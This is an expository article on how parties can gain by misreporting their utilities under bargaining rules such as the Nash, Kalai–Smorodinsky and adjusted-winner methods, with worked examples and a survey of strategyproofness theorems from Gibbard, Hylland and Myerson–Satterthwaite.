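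There is no longer a dominant report. Gómez finds that an efficient split can be an equilibrium if and only if neither party truly prefers the coin toss to it. Ann values the toss the same as a certain $50, and Ben the same as a certain $25, so every split that gives Ann between $50 and $75 qualifies. Gómez gets the same range of shares in an example with two goods. The honest split, which gives Ann $66.67, lies inside this range, while the even split from the game with concave reports lies at the end that is best for Ben. Gómez argues that allowing only concave reports favours the more risk-averse party, because it leaves the other party less room to lie.

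Because there are so many equilibria, it matters who can commit first. If Ann can make a report she can't take back, she can choose one that reaches one half only at $75 or just below. Ben must then accept about $25 or face a coin toss that is worth no more to him. If Ben commits first, he can insist on about $50 in the same way. Going first brings no such advantage when dominant strategies exist.

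Ann and Ben might also both hold out, Ann for $75 and Ben for $50. They then get the coin toss, and neither can do better by changing only their own report. But the toss is worth only as much as a sure $50 to Ann and a sure $25 to Ben, so a sure split could have given them $25 more in total.

### How much a liar can gain

An honest party gets at least half of its largest attainable gain under the Nash rule, so lying can at most double its gain. Ben raised his true utility by 22%, from 0.58 to 0.71, by claiming to be risk-neutral.

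A limit of the same size holds with many people. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, study voters who divide a budget among projects. Each voter names the projects they like, and their utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. Under the Nash rule, which here maximises the product of all the voters' utilities, lying can at most double a voter's utility. The limit is the same if voters can report any concave utility function. Under the egalitarian rule, which first makes the lowest utility as high as possible, the largest factor by which a voter can multiply their utility by lying grows in proportion to the number of projects.

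In one of their examples, a voter gains by lying under the egalitarian rule. Seven voters share a budget that can go to a park, a library and a pool. Two voters like only the park, three like the park and the library, one likes the library and the pool, and one likes only the pool. The rule gives half the budget to the park and half to the pool. If the voter who likes the library and the pool reports liking only the library, this split appears to give her nothing, so the rule gives a third to each project instead. Two thirds of the budget then goes to projects she likes, up from half.

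In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every electorate, but never by much. The egalitarian rule allowed far more profitable lies. So the Nash rule reduces the reward for lying in this setting but almost never removes it. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no rule that satisfies a fairness condition called average fair share can have a factor below 2. Roughly, this condition requires that a group of voters who all like the same project have an average utility at least equal to the group's share of the electorate.

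### Forcing a chosen outcome

The limit on the liar's gain doesn't limit how much the honest party can lose. Ben kept at least $25 in Gómez's game because Ann could not deny that $50 was better for her than nothing. But in many negotiations, people can't tell which options the other side likes. Stuart Armstrong's *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (2013) shows that Ann can then exploit both rules if she knows Ben's utilities and Ben is honest. She can make either rule choose any outcome that both of them truly prefer to no deal, by claiming that every other outcome is worse for her than no deal.

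Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between three plans. Plan A is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben, plan B is worth 7 to each, and plan C is worth 2 to Ann and 10 to Ben. Without an agreement, both get 0. If both report honestly, the products of their gains are 20, 49 and 20, so the Nash rule chooses B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also chooses B, because B gives each of them 70% of their largest possible gain.

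Now Ann claims that B and C are each worth −30 to her. Only A is better than no deal according to her report, so the Nash rule chooses A. Her true utility rises from 7 to 10, and Ben's falls from 7 to 2. Even if A were worth only 0.01 to Ben, she could force it with a more extreme claim, and it would look like the only deal available.

Ann's claim has to be this extreme because the rule can also choose lotteries. Suppose she says that B and C are each worth −1. She would then reject either one on its own, but by her claimed values, a lottery that usually gives A and sometimes gives C is still better for both parties than no deal. If C has probability p, her claimed gain is 10 − 11p and Ben's gain is 2 + 8p. The product peaks at p = 0.33, so Ann gets only a two-thirds chance of A. If she claims −30 instead, the product is (10 − 40p)(2 + 8p) = 20 − 320p², which is highest when p is zero, so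 she gets A for certain.

| Ann's claimed value for both B and C | What the Nash rule chooses | Ann's true expected utility | Ben's true expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 (honest) | B | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 0 | A 62.5%, C 37.5% | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| −1 | A 67%, C 33% | 7.36 | 4.64 |
| −10 | A 87.5%, C 12.5% | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| −30 | A | 10.00 | 2.00 |

If Ann claims exactly 0, she harms Ben without helping herself. The milder lies therefore gain her little or nothing, although they already harm Ben a good deal.

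The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is slightly harder to exploit. After Ann's claim of −30, the best acceptable lottery for Ben would give him 4, so plan A would give him only half of his largest gain while Ann got all of hers. The rule therefore gives C a probability of 1/12, which Ann can bring close to zero by claiming still larger losses. Armstrong describes how a liar can also adjust the reported value of the chosen outcome so that it looks equitable. He thinks this rule fares worst under such lying, because it gives up maximising anything in order to be fair, and the liar still gets to choose the outcome.

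The follow-up post *Lying in negotiations* extends the argument to any rule that depends only on the two utility functions and the disagreement point. An outcome is admissible if the rule would choose it for an honest Ben and some possible partner. A liar who knows Ben's utilities can get any admissible outcome by reporting that partner's utilities. Lying doesn't always help, though. If a coin toss decides who chooses the plan, Ann gets her favourite by honestly naming it whenever she wins the toss.

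Ann's lie works only if she knows Ben's utilities. Suppose that A is really worth −1 to Ben, but Ann thinks it is worth 2 and claims −200 for B and C to be on the safe side. To make up for A, Ben needs at least a 9% chance of C or a 12.5% chance of B. According to Ann's report, she can accept at most a 5% chance of either. They make no deal, and Ann gets 0 instead of the 7 she would have got by being honest. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that people hide their own utilities, or bargain with many partners at once so that one false report can't exploit them all.

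Ben also has to be honest, because if he makes the same claim in favour of C, there is no plan or lottery left that both say they prefer to no deal.

Finally, the example assumes that the mediator has to accept any report. If Ben could show that Ann had paid for a plan like B in the past, the mediator could reject her claim that it was worth −30 to her. When the parties are dividing cash, the mediator can reject such claims without investigating, because nobody would believe that Ann prefers nothing to $50.

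## What happens when every party misreports?

Ann could force plan A on an honest Ben by claiming that plans B and C were each worth −30 to her. If Ben makes the same claim about A and B, they make no deal, and each gets 0 instead of the 7 they would have got if both had been honest. According to Armstrong, when both parties lie like this, they normally reach no deal, unless one plan is better for both of them than all the others.

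But this pair of lies is not an equilibrium. If Ann expects Ben to lie, she does better to be honest, because the Nash rule then picks plan C and she gets 2. If she expects him to be honest, she does better to lie and get 10. Suppose each must choose between honesty and this one lie without knowing the other's choice. In one equilibrium Ann lies and Ben is honest, and in another they swap roles. In a third, each lies with a probability of 60%, so they fail to agree 36% of the time and get 4 each on average.

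Armstrong left open whether lying and counter-lying would eventually settle down. Sobel had already partly answered this for divisible goods in 1981, showing that both parties can misreport what they want and still reach a deal that is Pareto optimal by their true preferences.

### The distortion game with several goods

In a distortion game, each party reports a utility function, a bargaining rule turns the reports into a deal, and the parties judge the deal by their true utilities. In the version that Kıbrıs studies, each party starts with some of every good and keeps it if there is no deal. The reported utility function must be concave, and it can't decrease as the party gets more of a good, so Ann can't claim that she would rather have nothing than wine.

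Each party's reported utility is often the same under several divisions of the goods, so each party proposes a division along with its report. If the average of the proposals is one of these tied divisions, the parties carry it out. Otherwise, they use a tied division that the game's rules specify in advance.

The result relies on competitive equilibrium, which works like the competitive rule for dividing goods, except that each party's budget is the value of what it owns. In a constrained competitive equilibrium, no party can ask for more of a good than exists. If the parties start with equal shares of everything, they have equal budgets, and the equilibrium is called a competitive equilibrium from equal division.

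Sobel studied two people dividing goods that neither owns, under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. He proved that every constrained competitive equilibrium with equal budgets, calculated from the true utilities, is also an equilibrium outcome of the distortion game. Kıbrıs extended the result to goods that the parties already own, to any number of parties, and to every rule that is Pareto optimal and individually rational under the reported utilities. The parties reach these outcomes by reporting linear utility functions that value each good in proportion to its competitive price.

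### Two lies that cancel out

Suppose Ann and Ben each own half a unit of wine and half a unit of oil. Ann's true utility is x^(3/4)·y^(1/4) and Ben's is x^(1/4)·y^(3/4), where x is the party's amount of wine and y is its amount of oil. These are Cobb–Douglas utility functions, whose exponents give the fraction of its budget that a party would spend on each good. Without a deal, each party has a utility of 0.5.

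By symmetry, wine and oil have the same price in the competitive equilibrium. If that price is 1, each party has a budget of 1. Ann spends three quarters of hers on wine and a quarter on oil, so she gets 0.75 units of wine and 0.25 of oil. Ben gets 0.25 of wine and 0.75 of oil. Each has a utility of about 0.570.

In the distortion game, both report the utility function x + y and propose this division. Both reports are false, because Ann prefers wine and Ben prefers oil. According to the reports, each party starts with a utility of 1, and their utilities add up to 2 however they divide the goods. An individually rational rule must therefore give each a reported utility of exactly 1. Any division that gives each party one unit of goods in total does this, and their proposals determine which of these divisions they get.

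Ann can't do better by changing her report. Ben claims that any unit of wine or oil is worth 1 to him, so an individually rational rule must give him at least one unit in total. That leaves Ann with at most one unit. By her true preferences, the best such bundle is 0.75 of wine and 0.25 of oil, which she already has. The same reasoning applies to Ben.

Honesty would not have been an equilibrium here. The table shows the true utilities under the Nash rule, with Ann's first.

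| | Ben is honest | Ben reports x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is honest | 0.570, 0.570 | 0.535, 0.604 |
| Ann reports x + y | 0.604, 0.535 | 0.570, 0.570 |

If Ben alone lies, he seems to gain nothing from trading wine for oil one for one, so Ann has to give him about 0.265 of oil for 0.204 of wine. When both lie, they trade one for one, as they would if both were honest.

### Why linear reports lead to a competitive outcome

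A converse also holds for two parties. If both report linear utility functions and neither can gain by changing its report or proposal, the outcome is a constrained competitive equilibrium for the true utilities. For three or more parties, Kıbrıs also assumes what he calls interiority, which means that every party prefers any bundle containing some of every good to any bundle that lacks at least one good. Cobb–Douglas utilities satisfy this condition.

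Suppose two parties report different relative values for wine and oil. By their reports, they should keep trading until one of them runs out of one good. Under interiority, a party that has run out of a good would have done better by reporting honestly, because the rule would then have given it at least as much utility as the goods it started with. The reported relative values must therefore agree in equilibrium.

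Once the parties' reports agree, all divisions that give each party goods with the same reported value as its original goods are tied. A party can move the average of the proposals to any of these divisions by changing its own proposal. If no party has a reason to do so, each must already hold the bundle it likes best among those worth as much as its original goods, so the reported values work as competitive prices.

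This makes the mediator's choice of rule almost irrelevant. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can give different outcomes when the parties report honestly, but they have the same set of outcomes in this kind of equilibrium. The competitive outcomes also depend only on how the parties rank bundles, so Ben no longer gets worse terms for being risk-averse. Crawford and Varian's result for cash had the same effect.

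The outcome still depends heavily on what each party owns at the start. If Ann owned 60% of both goods, the competitive price of wine would be 11/9 of the price of oil. Ann and Ben would both report those relative values, and Ann would end up with 82% of the wine and a third of the oil.

Sobel's version, where nobody owns the goods, protects each party as Gómez's game does, by guaranteeing them at least half of their reported utility range. If Ben reports x + y, his range runs from 0 to 2, so he again gets at least one unit in total. The egalitarian rule gives no such guarantee to parties that own nothing, which is why understatement had no natural limit under that rule.

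### Other rules and more parties

*Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) shows that the result also holds for a form of utilitarianism that sets each party's utility at 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best, then maximises the sum. For any number of parties, the constrained competitive equilibria with equal budgets are again equilibrium outcomes. The 1998 working paper of the same title gives conditions under which there are no other equilibrium outcomes, as long as the parties don't randomise.

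The lies take a different form under this rule. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and the mediator accepts reports that level off. Ben's best lie under the Nash rule was to claim that every dollar was worth the same to him. Here, he can claim that each of his first 50 dollars adds 1/50 to his utility and that more money adds nothing. To get more than $50, Ann would have to claim that the dollars beyond her fiftieth add at least 1/50 each. Her report must be concave, so her earlier dollars would have to add at least as much, and her reported utility would exceed the maximum of 1. Ben is therefore sure of $50. If both make his claim, they split the money evenly.

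Lahiri (1989), in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, proves a similar result for two people who report their utilities to a mediator, who then picks a division that is fair according to those reports. Every competitive equilibrium with equal budgets under the true utilities is again an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game.

Larger groups are harder to analyse because everyone's report affects what everyone else can attain. Thomson (1984), in *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, avoids this problem by assuming that each person's utility is linear in one good, such as money. He finds that all rules with a certain monotonicity property become essentially equivalent to the competitive rule when people manipulate them. Under most other rules of interest, the preferences people report in equilibrium make the starting position look efficient. This also happens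 in the wine and oil example, where Ann and Ben claim that no trade could benefit them both but still trade.

Thomson (1988), in *The manipulability of the Shapley-value*, studies a rule based on how much each person adds to the groups he or she could join. The constrained competitive allocations for people's true preferences are also equilibrium allocations under this rule. Under two slightly altered versions of the rule, they are the only equilibrium allocations.

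### Goods that both parties use

The favourable result is less reliable when the parties bargain over a public good, which everyone uses together. Suppose Ann and Ben have $50 each and can spend it on a shared garden. Each dollar spent on the garden is worth 70 cents to each of them, or $1.40 in total. If they spend all $100, the garden is worth $70 to each.

For public goods, the counterpart of a competitive equilibrium is a Lindahl equilibrium. Each person pays a personal price per unit, the prices add up to the cost when the good is produced, and at those prices everyone wants the same amount. If Ann and Ben each pay 50 cents per dollar of garden, both want to spend everything. Kıbrıs proves that Lindahl outcomes are always equilibria of the distortion game. Ann and Ben can reach theirs if each claims that a dollar of garden is worth 50 cents.

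But suppose each of them claims only 10 cents. The garden then seems to be worth only 20 cents per dollar, so the rule leaves it unbuilt. Ann can't gain by changing only her own claim. An individually rational rule can't make Ben pay more than the 10 cents he claims, so she would have to pay at least 90 cents of each dollar for something worth 70 cents to her. The same is true for Ben, so each is left with $50. One of Kıbrıs's counterexamples has this structure, and it holds for every Pareto optimal and individually rational rule that responds continuously to the reports.

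Interiority would rule this out. If Ann preferred any mixture of money and garden to having no garden, she would pay 90 cents per dollar for at least a small one. Kıbrıs needs this assumption for public goods, but not for two parties dividing private goods.

In another of his counterexamples, one party chooses the deal, as long as the other doesn't lose by it. Ann's report determines which party chooses. In equilibrium, the two parties put 70% of their resources into the public good. Given their true preferences, both would rather put in 80%, even if Ann paid for the difference.

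### When the mediator restricts the reports

Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, are more pessimistic about lying. They consider two-party methods that always choose a deal that is Pareto optimal according to the reports, in negotiations where the starting point is one of the possible deals. Under any such method, at least one party can gain by lying. If the lie changes which deals appear to be Pareto optimal, the method may choose a deal that is Pareto optimal according to the reports but not according to the parties' true preferences.

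Under the egalitarian or Nash rule, parties can lie without changing which deals appear Pareto optimal, because they don't have to misstate how they rank the deals. Under the egalitarian rule, a party can shrink all the utilities it reports, and under the Nash rule, it can claim to love risk. Lies can change which deals appear Pareto optimal under other rules, and also under these two if parties can only report utility functions of a fixed form. For instance, some negotiation software asks users only for the weights in a formula. Those weights determine the ranking, so users can't lie without misstating it.

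In the wine and oil example, suppose neither party owns the goods, the mediator uses the Nash rule, and each party can report only the exponent on wine in a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponent on oil is 1 minus the exponent on wine. If Ann reports a and Ben reports b, the rule gives Ann a/(a + b) of the wine and (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) of the oil. When both are honest, a is 0.75 and b is 0.25, and they get the same division as before.

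Ann now gains by reporting a somewhat lower exponent, because she gets more oil and gives up relatively little wine. In equilibrium, she reports 0.634 and Ben reports 0.366. Ann gets 63.4% of the wine and 36.6% of the oil, and Ben gets the reverse. Each has a true utility of about 0.553, compared with 0.570 if both had reported truthfully. They could both gain by trading more, but they have each understated how much they want to trade.

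If the mediator also accepts linear reports, the efficient division becomes an equilibrium again, even though the parties' tastes and the rule are the same. Linear reports also misstate the parties' rankings, and so change which deals look Pareto optimal. But when both parties report x + y, every division that wastes nothing looks Pareto optimal, including those that really are, and the parties' proposals can pick one of the truly optimal divisions. With Cobb–Douglas reports, the rule selects a single division, so the proposals have no effect. Barzanti and Mastroleo are right that lying can make a nominally efficient method inefficient, but a false set of Pareto optimal deals does not always lead to an inefficient deal.

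### Many equilibria and near misses

Sobel proved that good equilibria exist, but not that parties who lie will reach one. Gómez points out that nobody had characterised all the equilibria when parties can misstate their rankings, and that Sobel gave an example with non-linear reports.

A related game can have many equilibria. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, reports a theorem by the economist Leonid Hurwicz about two people who trade two goods at competitive prices and misreport what they would buy. Hurwicz found that a division of the goods is an equilibrium outcome whenever each person makes some fraction, from none to all, of the trade they would truly like to make at the given price. In the example, Ann would truly like to swap 0.25 of her oil for 0.25 of wine at equal prices. That swap is an equilibrium outcome, and so is any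 smaller swap at those prices, including no trade.

Thomson uses the size of this set of outcomes to measure how open a mechanism is to manipulation. He finds that competitive prices for private goods and Lindahl prices for public goods are equally manipulable by this measure. He also considers people who hide or destroy what they own, for example by misreporting oil reserves or destroying crops. Kıbrıs, by contrast, assumes that everyone can see what the parties own.

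The good equilibrium also requires the parties to coordinate closely. Suppose Ben reports x + y, but Ann misjudges the competitive price and reports 1.1x + y. By these reports, Ann values wine slightly more than Ben does, so a Pareto optimal rule has to move wine to her and oil to him until she has no oil left or he has no wine left. The Nash rule gives Ann 97.7% of the wine and no oil. Her true utility is 0, because she needs some of both goods. Ben gets all the oil and 2.3% of the wine, for a true utility of 0.39. Both would have been better off with no deal, which would have left each with a utility of 0.5.

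To avoid such accidents, Ann has to know what Ben will report, or know both their tastes well enough to work out the price. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could publish the result or allow only linear reports. Ann would then know what kind of function to report, but not which prices to use. *Lying in negotiations* leaves open how far either party can exploit the other if both hide their utilities.

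### Misreporting under adjusted winner

Adjusted winner, by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, is a practical procedure for dividing several goods between two parties using linear reports. Each party spreads 100 points over the goods, and each good goes to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total then hands over goods, or parts of them, until both have the same total. The order of the transfers keeps the result Pareto optimal according to the reported points.

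Suppose wine is worth 75 points to Ann and 25 to Ben, oil is worth 25 to Ann and 75 to Ben, and half of a good is worth half its points. The table shows what they gain or lose by lying.

| Points for wine (Ann, Ben) | Who gets what | Ann's true points | Ben's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 25 (honest) | Ann the wine, Ben the oil | 75 | 75 |
| 26, 25 | Ann the wine and 33% of the oil, Ben the rest | 83 | 50 |
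| 51, 49 | Ann the wine, Ben the oil | 75 | 75 |
| 26, 74 | Ann the oil, Ben the wine | 25 | 25 |

If Ann knows that Ben is honest, she can report just enough points for the wine to win it, and then collect some oil because her total looks low. If both try this, each gets the good they want less. But if both report close to 50 points for each good, they hide most of their preferences and still get the honest division. Neither can then gain much by changing their report. If Ben gives the wine 49 points, for example, Ann can get the wine and at most about 2% of the oil.

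In a laboratory test of adjusted winner, pairs of players divided two goods, and the experimenters varied what each player knew about the other's values. Players who knew that they ranked the goods differently misreported their values greatly, but the divisions were still close to the maximum for efficiency and envy-freeness (neither player preferring the other's share). This result fits the case in which Ann reports 51 and Ben 49.

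When the players wanted the same good and knew each other's values, their divisions moved towards efficiency, but only a third were envy-free. When they were less certain of each other's values, they misreported heavily but found it harder to tailor their misreports to the other player. Twice as many divisions were envy-free, and efficiency was higher.

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reviews experiments in which buyers offer less than they are willing to pay and sellers ask for more than they would accept. It quotes earlier researchers who had tried bonuses for honest bids and concluded that, in the short term, players were too inclined to misreport for bonuses to work at a reasonable cost.

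## Can any rule make honesty the best policy?

Giving Ann and Ben $50 each is strategyproof but ignores what they want. The egalitarian, utilitarian, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules use their utility functions, but each rewards some lie. Armstrong gave a short proof, with diagrams, that every rule rewards some lie if it is Pareto optimal according to the reports and treats the parties symmetrically.

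### A proof from two problems

The proof compares two bargaining problems with five plans each. The rule may also choose lotteries between plans. In each pair below, the first number is Ann's utility and the second is Ben's.

| | First problem, true utilities | Second problem, true utilities | Utilities reported after one lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Plan 2 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
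| Plan 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Plan 4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Plan 5 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Both problems are symmetric, because swapping Ann's and Ben's numbers gives the same list of pairs. If both parties are honest, the rule must therefore give them equal utilities, and Pareto optimality makes these as high as possible. The rule picks plan 2 in the first problem, with 0.95 each, and plan 5 in the second, with 0.55 each.

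Suppose Ben lies in the first problem and claims that plan 2 is worth only 0.4 to him. In the second problem, Ann lies instead and claims that plan 2 is worth 0.95 to her and plan 4 is worth 0.6. The mediator hears the list in the last column both times, so the rule must choose the same outcome.

According to that list, a Pareto optimal outcome can mix plan 2 with plan 1 or with plan 3, but not with both. If the rule gives plan 1 any probability, Ben gains by lying in the first problem. He really values plan 1 at 1 and plan 2 at 0.95, so he gets more than 0.95. If the rule gives plan 1 no probability, Ann gains by lying in the second problem. She really values plan 2 at 0.6 and plan 3 at 1, so she gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

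With a disagreement point of zero, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both reward Ben. He gets about 0.96 under Nash and 0.97 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The utilitarian rule chooses plan 2 with certainty, which rewards Ann.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the rule could respond to the false list by choosing plan 4, which gives each party 0.6 according to the reports. Neither Ben nor Ann would then gain by lying, since Ben would really get 0.6 instead of 0.95 and Ann 0.4 instead of 0.55. Armstrong replied that plan 4 is not Pareto optimal according to the reports, because a lottery that gives plan 2 with probability 20/31 and plan 1 with probability 11/31 would give each party 0.61. This reply depends on lotteries, so the proof doesn't cover rules that can't use them.

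Another reader doubted the symmetry assumption, because a negotiation between a liar and an honest person isn't symmetric. But the assumption only concerns the reported utilities, since the rule can't take anyone's true utilities into account. Armstrong agreed with a third reader that the liar needs to know the other party's utilities and the available plans. He also accepted that the proof shows an incentive to lie only for someone who can get away with it.

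The proof does not apply to rules that are not Pareto optimal. For example, if a coin toss decides who chooses the plan, neither party gains by lying. In the first problem, however, the winner would choose plan 1 or plan 3, so each party would have an expected utility of 0.5 when both could have had 0.95.

### What the voting theorems rule out

Older theorems reach similar conclusions without assuming symmetry. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the best-known one, which covers voting rules that use rankings, involve no chance and can produce at least three outcomes. Every such rule either lets some voter gain by misreporting or makes one voter a dictator, who always gets their first choice.

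Gibbard derived this from a more general theorem about procedures in which people's actions determine the outcome. If chance plays no role, only a trivial procedure gives every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences are. Asking people for utility functions instead of rankings therefore doesn't help if the rule excludes lotteries.

Three later results allow lotteries. They differ in what the parties can report.

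| Result | What each party can report | Strategyproof rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard 1977 | A ranking without ties | Mixtures of one-person and two-outcome rules |
| Gibbard 1978 | One of a finite number of messages | The same mixtures |
| Hylland 1980 | Any utility function | Random dictatorships, if the rule respects unanimity |

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) assumes that voters judge lotteries by their utilities but can only submit rankings. A one-person rule counts only one voter's ballot. A two-outcome rule lets the ballots decide only between two options fixed in advance. A mixture picks one of these rules at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the ballots.

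The theorem in Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, covers rough statements of intensity, such as marks out of ten, but not reports of arbitrary utility functions, because there are infinitely many of those. An unpublished theorem by Aanund Hylland does cover them. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, gave a simpler proof of Hylland's theorem. One step of that proof was wrong, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, replaced it.

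Hylland assumes at least three options and a rule that chooses an option for certain whenever it is everyone's favourite. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a random dictatorship. Each party has a fixed probability of becoming the dictator, and the rule adopts the dictator's favourite option.

An argument in Gibbard's paper shows that a rule that makes honesty the best policy can use little of the information in a ranking. Suppose Ben prefers plans A and B to plan C, and swapping A and B on his ballot would raise the chance that the rule picks one of them. If he cares a lot about avoiding C and hardly cares whether A or B wins, he will swap them dishonestly. To prevent this, the combined chance of A and B must stay the same when he swaps them. The same holds when he reorders his top three options, his top four and so on.

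Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) prove in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* that any voting rule that makes honesty the best policy and satisfies a continuity condition can use only voters' rankings of the options. This holds even if voters report their utilities, which could in principle give the rule more information.

These theorems apply to bargaining over a list of plans if one of the options is "no deal" and the parties may have any preferences. Hylland's theorem then leaves only rules under which Ann decides with some fixed probability and Ben decides otherwise. Such a rule can't be individually rational for all preferences. Suppose Ann has a 50% chance of deciding, and Ben values her favourite plan at 0, no deal at 0.9 and his own favourite at 1. He expects 0.5 from the rule, so he would rather not take part.

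A two-outcome rule can protect both parties from this. The mediator could pick plan B in advance and adopt it only if both say they prefer it to no deal. Neither has a reason to lie, and neither can end up worse off than with no deal. But because the mediator has to pick the plan before learning anything about what the parties want, they may both prefer plan A.

### Why a random dictator is honest, and what it costs

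Under a random dictatorship, a party's report matters only if chance makes that party the dictator. The party then gets whatever it names as its favourite, so it does best to name its true favourite. Lying can't change its chance of becoming the dictator.

The drawback of random dictatorship is that it can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Dutta and colleagues give an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, in which each voter has a different favourite but they all rank the remaining option second. If each voter's favourite is worth 1, the common second choice 0.9 and everything else 0, random dictatorship gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001, while the common second choice would give each of them 0.9.

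The same happens with the earlier plans A, B and C, which are worth 10, 7 and 2 to Ann and 2, 7 and 10 to Ben. Tossing a coin to choose the dictator gives A or C, so each expects 6. Both A and C are Pareto optimal, but the lottery between them isn't, because both parties prefer B to it. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that if the lottery itself must always be Pareto optimal, the only strategyproof rule is one that makes the same person dictator every time.

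Before trading wine for oil, Ann and Ben each had a utility of 0.5. Under a random dictatorship, each has an even chance of taking everything, which would give a utility of 1. That chance is worth 0.5, so neither gains anything over not trading, whereas an honest trade would have given each of them 0.570.

A dictator who is indifferent between several options can let the other party choose among them. If Ann had no use for oil, she could take the wine and let Ben have the oil. Even when people can be indifferent, the only reasonable strategyproof rules are still weak forms of random dictatorship, according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015).

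*Lying in negotiations* conjectures that only variants of random dictatorship are strategyproof, and that allowing more gains from trade always makes a bargaining rule more exploitable. Hylland's theorem supports the first claim for rules that respect unanimity, if no preferences are ruled out. The second claim is too strong. A rule that always picks plan B is better for both Ann and Ben than tossing a coin to choose a dictator, and lying can't change the result, though the rule does badly for parties with other preferences.

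### Trading goods that people already own

According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when people own goods and can trade them, no rule with dominant strategies always leads to a Pareto optimal and individually rational outcome. Ledyard, in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, compares this result with the theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Hurwicz's theorem requires that everyone be free to refuse to trade, in place of their requirement that there be no dictator.

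The wine and oil example shows why such a rule fails. Suppose Ann honestly reports her exponents of 3/4 on wine and 1/4 on oil, while Ben again claims that every unit of either good is worth 1 to him. As before, an individually rational rule can give Ann at most one unit of goods in total. Pareto optimality requires her to hold three times as much wine as oil, because only then does she value a little more of each good equally, as Ben claims to. She therefore gets at most 0.75 units of wine and 0.25 units of oil. That leaves Ben with at least 0.25 units of wine and 0.75 units of oil, which is worth 0.570 to him.

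Ann can secure 0.570 with the same lie. A strategyproof rule must therefore give each of them at least 0.570 when both are honest, and only the competitive division does so. For other Cobb–Douglas tastes, similar lies at other prices again rule out every division except the competitive one.

But Ann can manipulate competitive prices. If she reports an exponent of 0.58 on wine instead of 0.75, she seems to want wine less, and its price falls to 71% of the price of oil. She buys less wine than if she had been honest, but at a lower price, and her utility rises from 0.570 to 0.592.

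This incentive shrinks quickly as the market grows, because each person's report has less effect on the price. With ten people like Ann and ten like Ben, Ann's best lie of this kind would raise her utility by only about 0.02%. Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that people in large economies usually gain little by misreporting what they would buy, but that the equilibrium outcome can still be far from the competitive one.

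### What money can repair

Hylland's theorem assumes that the parties can have any preferences. More is possible if each party values money linearly and the only unknown is what an item is worth to each. Mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome, often makes these assumptions.

The field relies on the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson applied to bargaining in 1979. According to the Nobel Prize website (2018), this insight greatly simplifies the analysis of such problems. Suppose people will misreport predictably under a given rule. A new mediator can ask for their true preferences, make the same misreports for them and apply the old rule. They gain nothing by lying to this mediator, because the mediator already tells the most profitable lie for each of them. In Crawford and Varian's game, for example, the new mediator would replace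 each party's report with a straight line and give each party $50.

A mediator can therefore always make honesty an equilibrium, but only by accepting the outcome that lying would have produced. This is weaker than strategyproofness because, in Myerson's setting, each party expects honesty to be best only on average, given its beliefs about the other party, and only if the other party is honest too.

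Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle in 1983 to study a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an item. Suppose Ann owns a bicycle that Ben might buy. Their values for it are independent, and each is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Trade is efficient if it happens whenever Ben values the bicycle more than Ann does. They would then trade half the time, and the gain would average $16.67 over all cases, counting those without trade as zero. In the literature, where values run from 0 to 1, this gain appears as 1/6.

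The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no arrangement can achieve all of this gain if honesty is an equilibrium, both parties take part voluntarily and nobody outside provides money. It holds whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in them is possible. If Ann's value were always below $50 and Ben's always above it, a fixed price of $50 would achieve all of the gain and meet all three conditions.

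In a double auction, Ann names an asking price and Ben names a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between. There is an equilibrium in which Ann asks for $25 plus two thirds of her value and Ben bids $8.33 plus two thirds of his. If the bicycle is worth $40 to Ann and $60 to Ben, she asks for $51.67 and he bids $48.33, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have gained them $20 in total.

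In this equilibrium, they trade only if Ben's value exceeds Ann's by at least $25, which happens 28% of the time. The average gain, counting cases with no trade as zero, is $14.06, or 9/64 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for these values, no voluntary arrangement without a subsidy does better than the double auction.

Other payment schemes give up a different requirement.

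| Arrangement | Average gain from trade | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $50, if both accept | $12.50 | Efficiency |
| Double auction | $14.06 | Efficiency |
| Subsidised trade | $16.67 | Budget balance |
| Payments based on expected effects | $16.67 | Voluntary participation |

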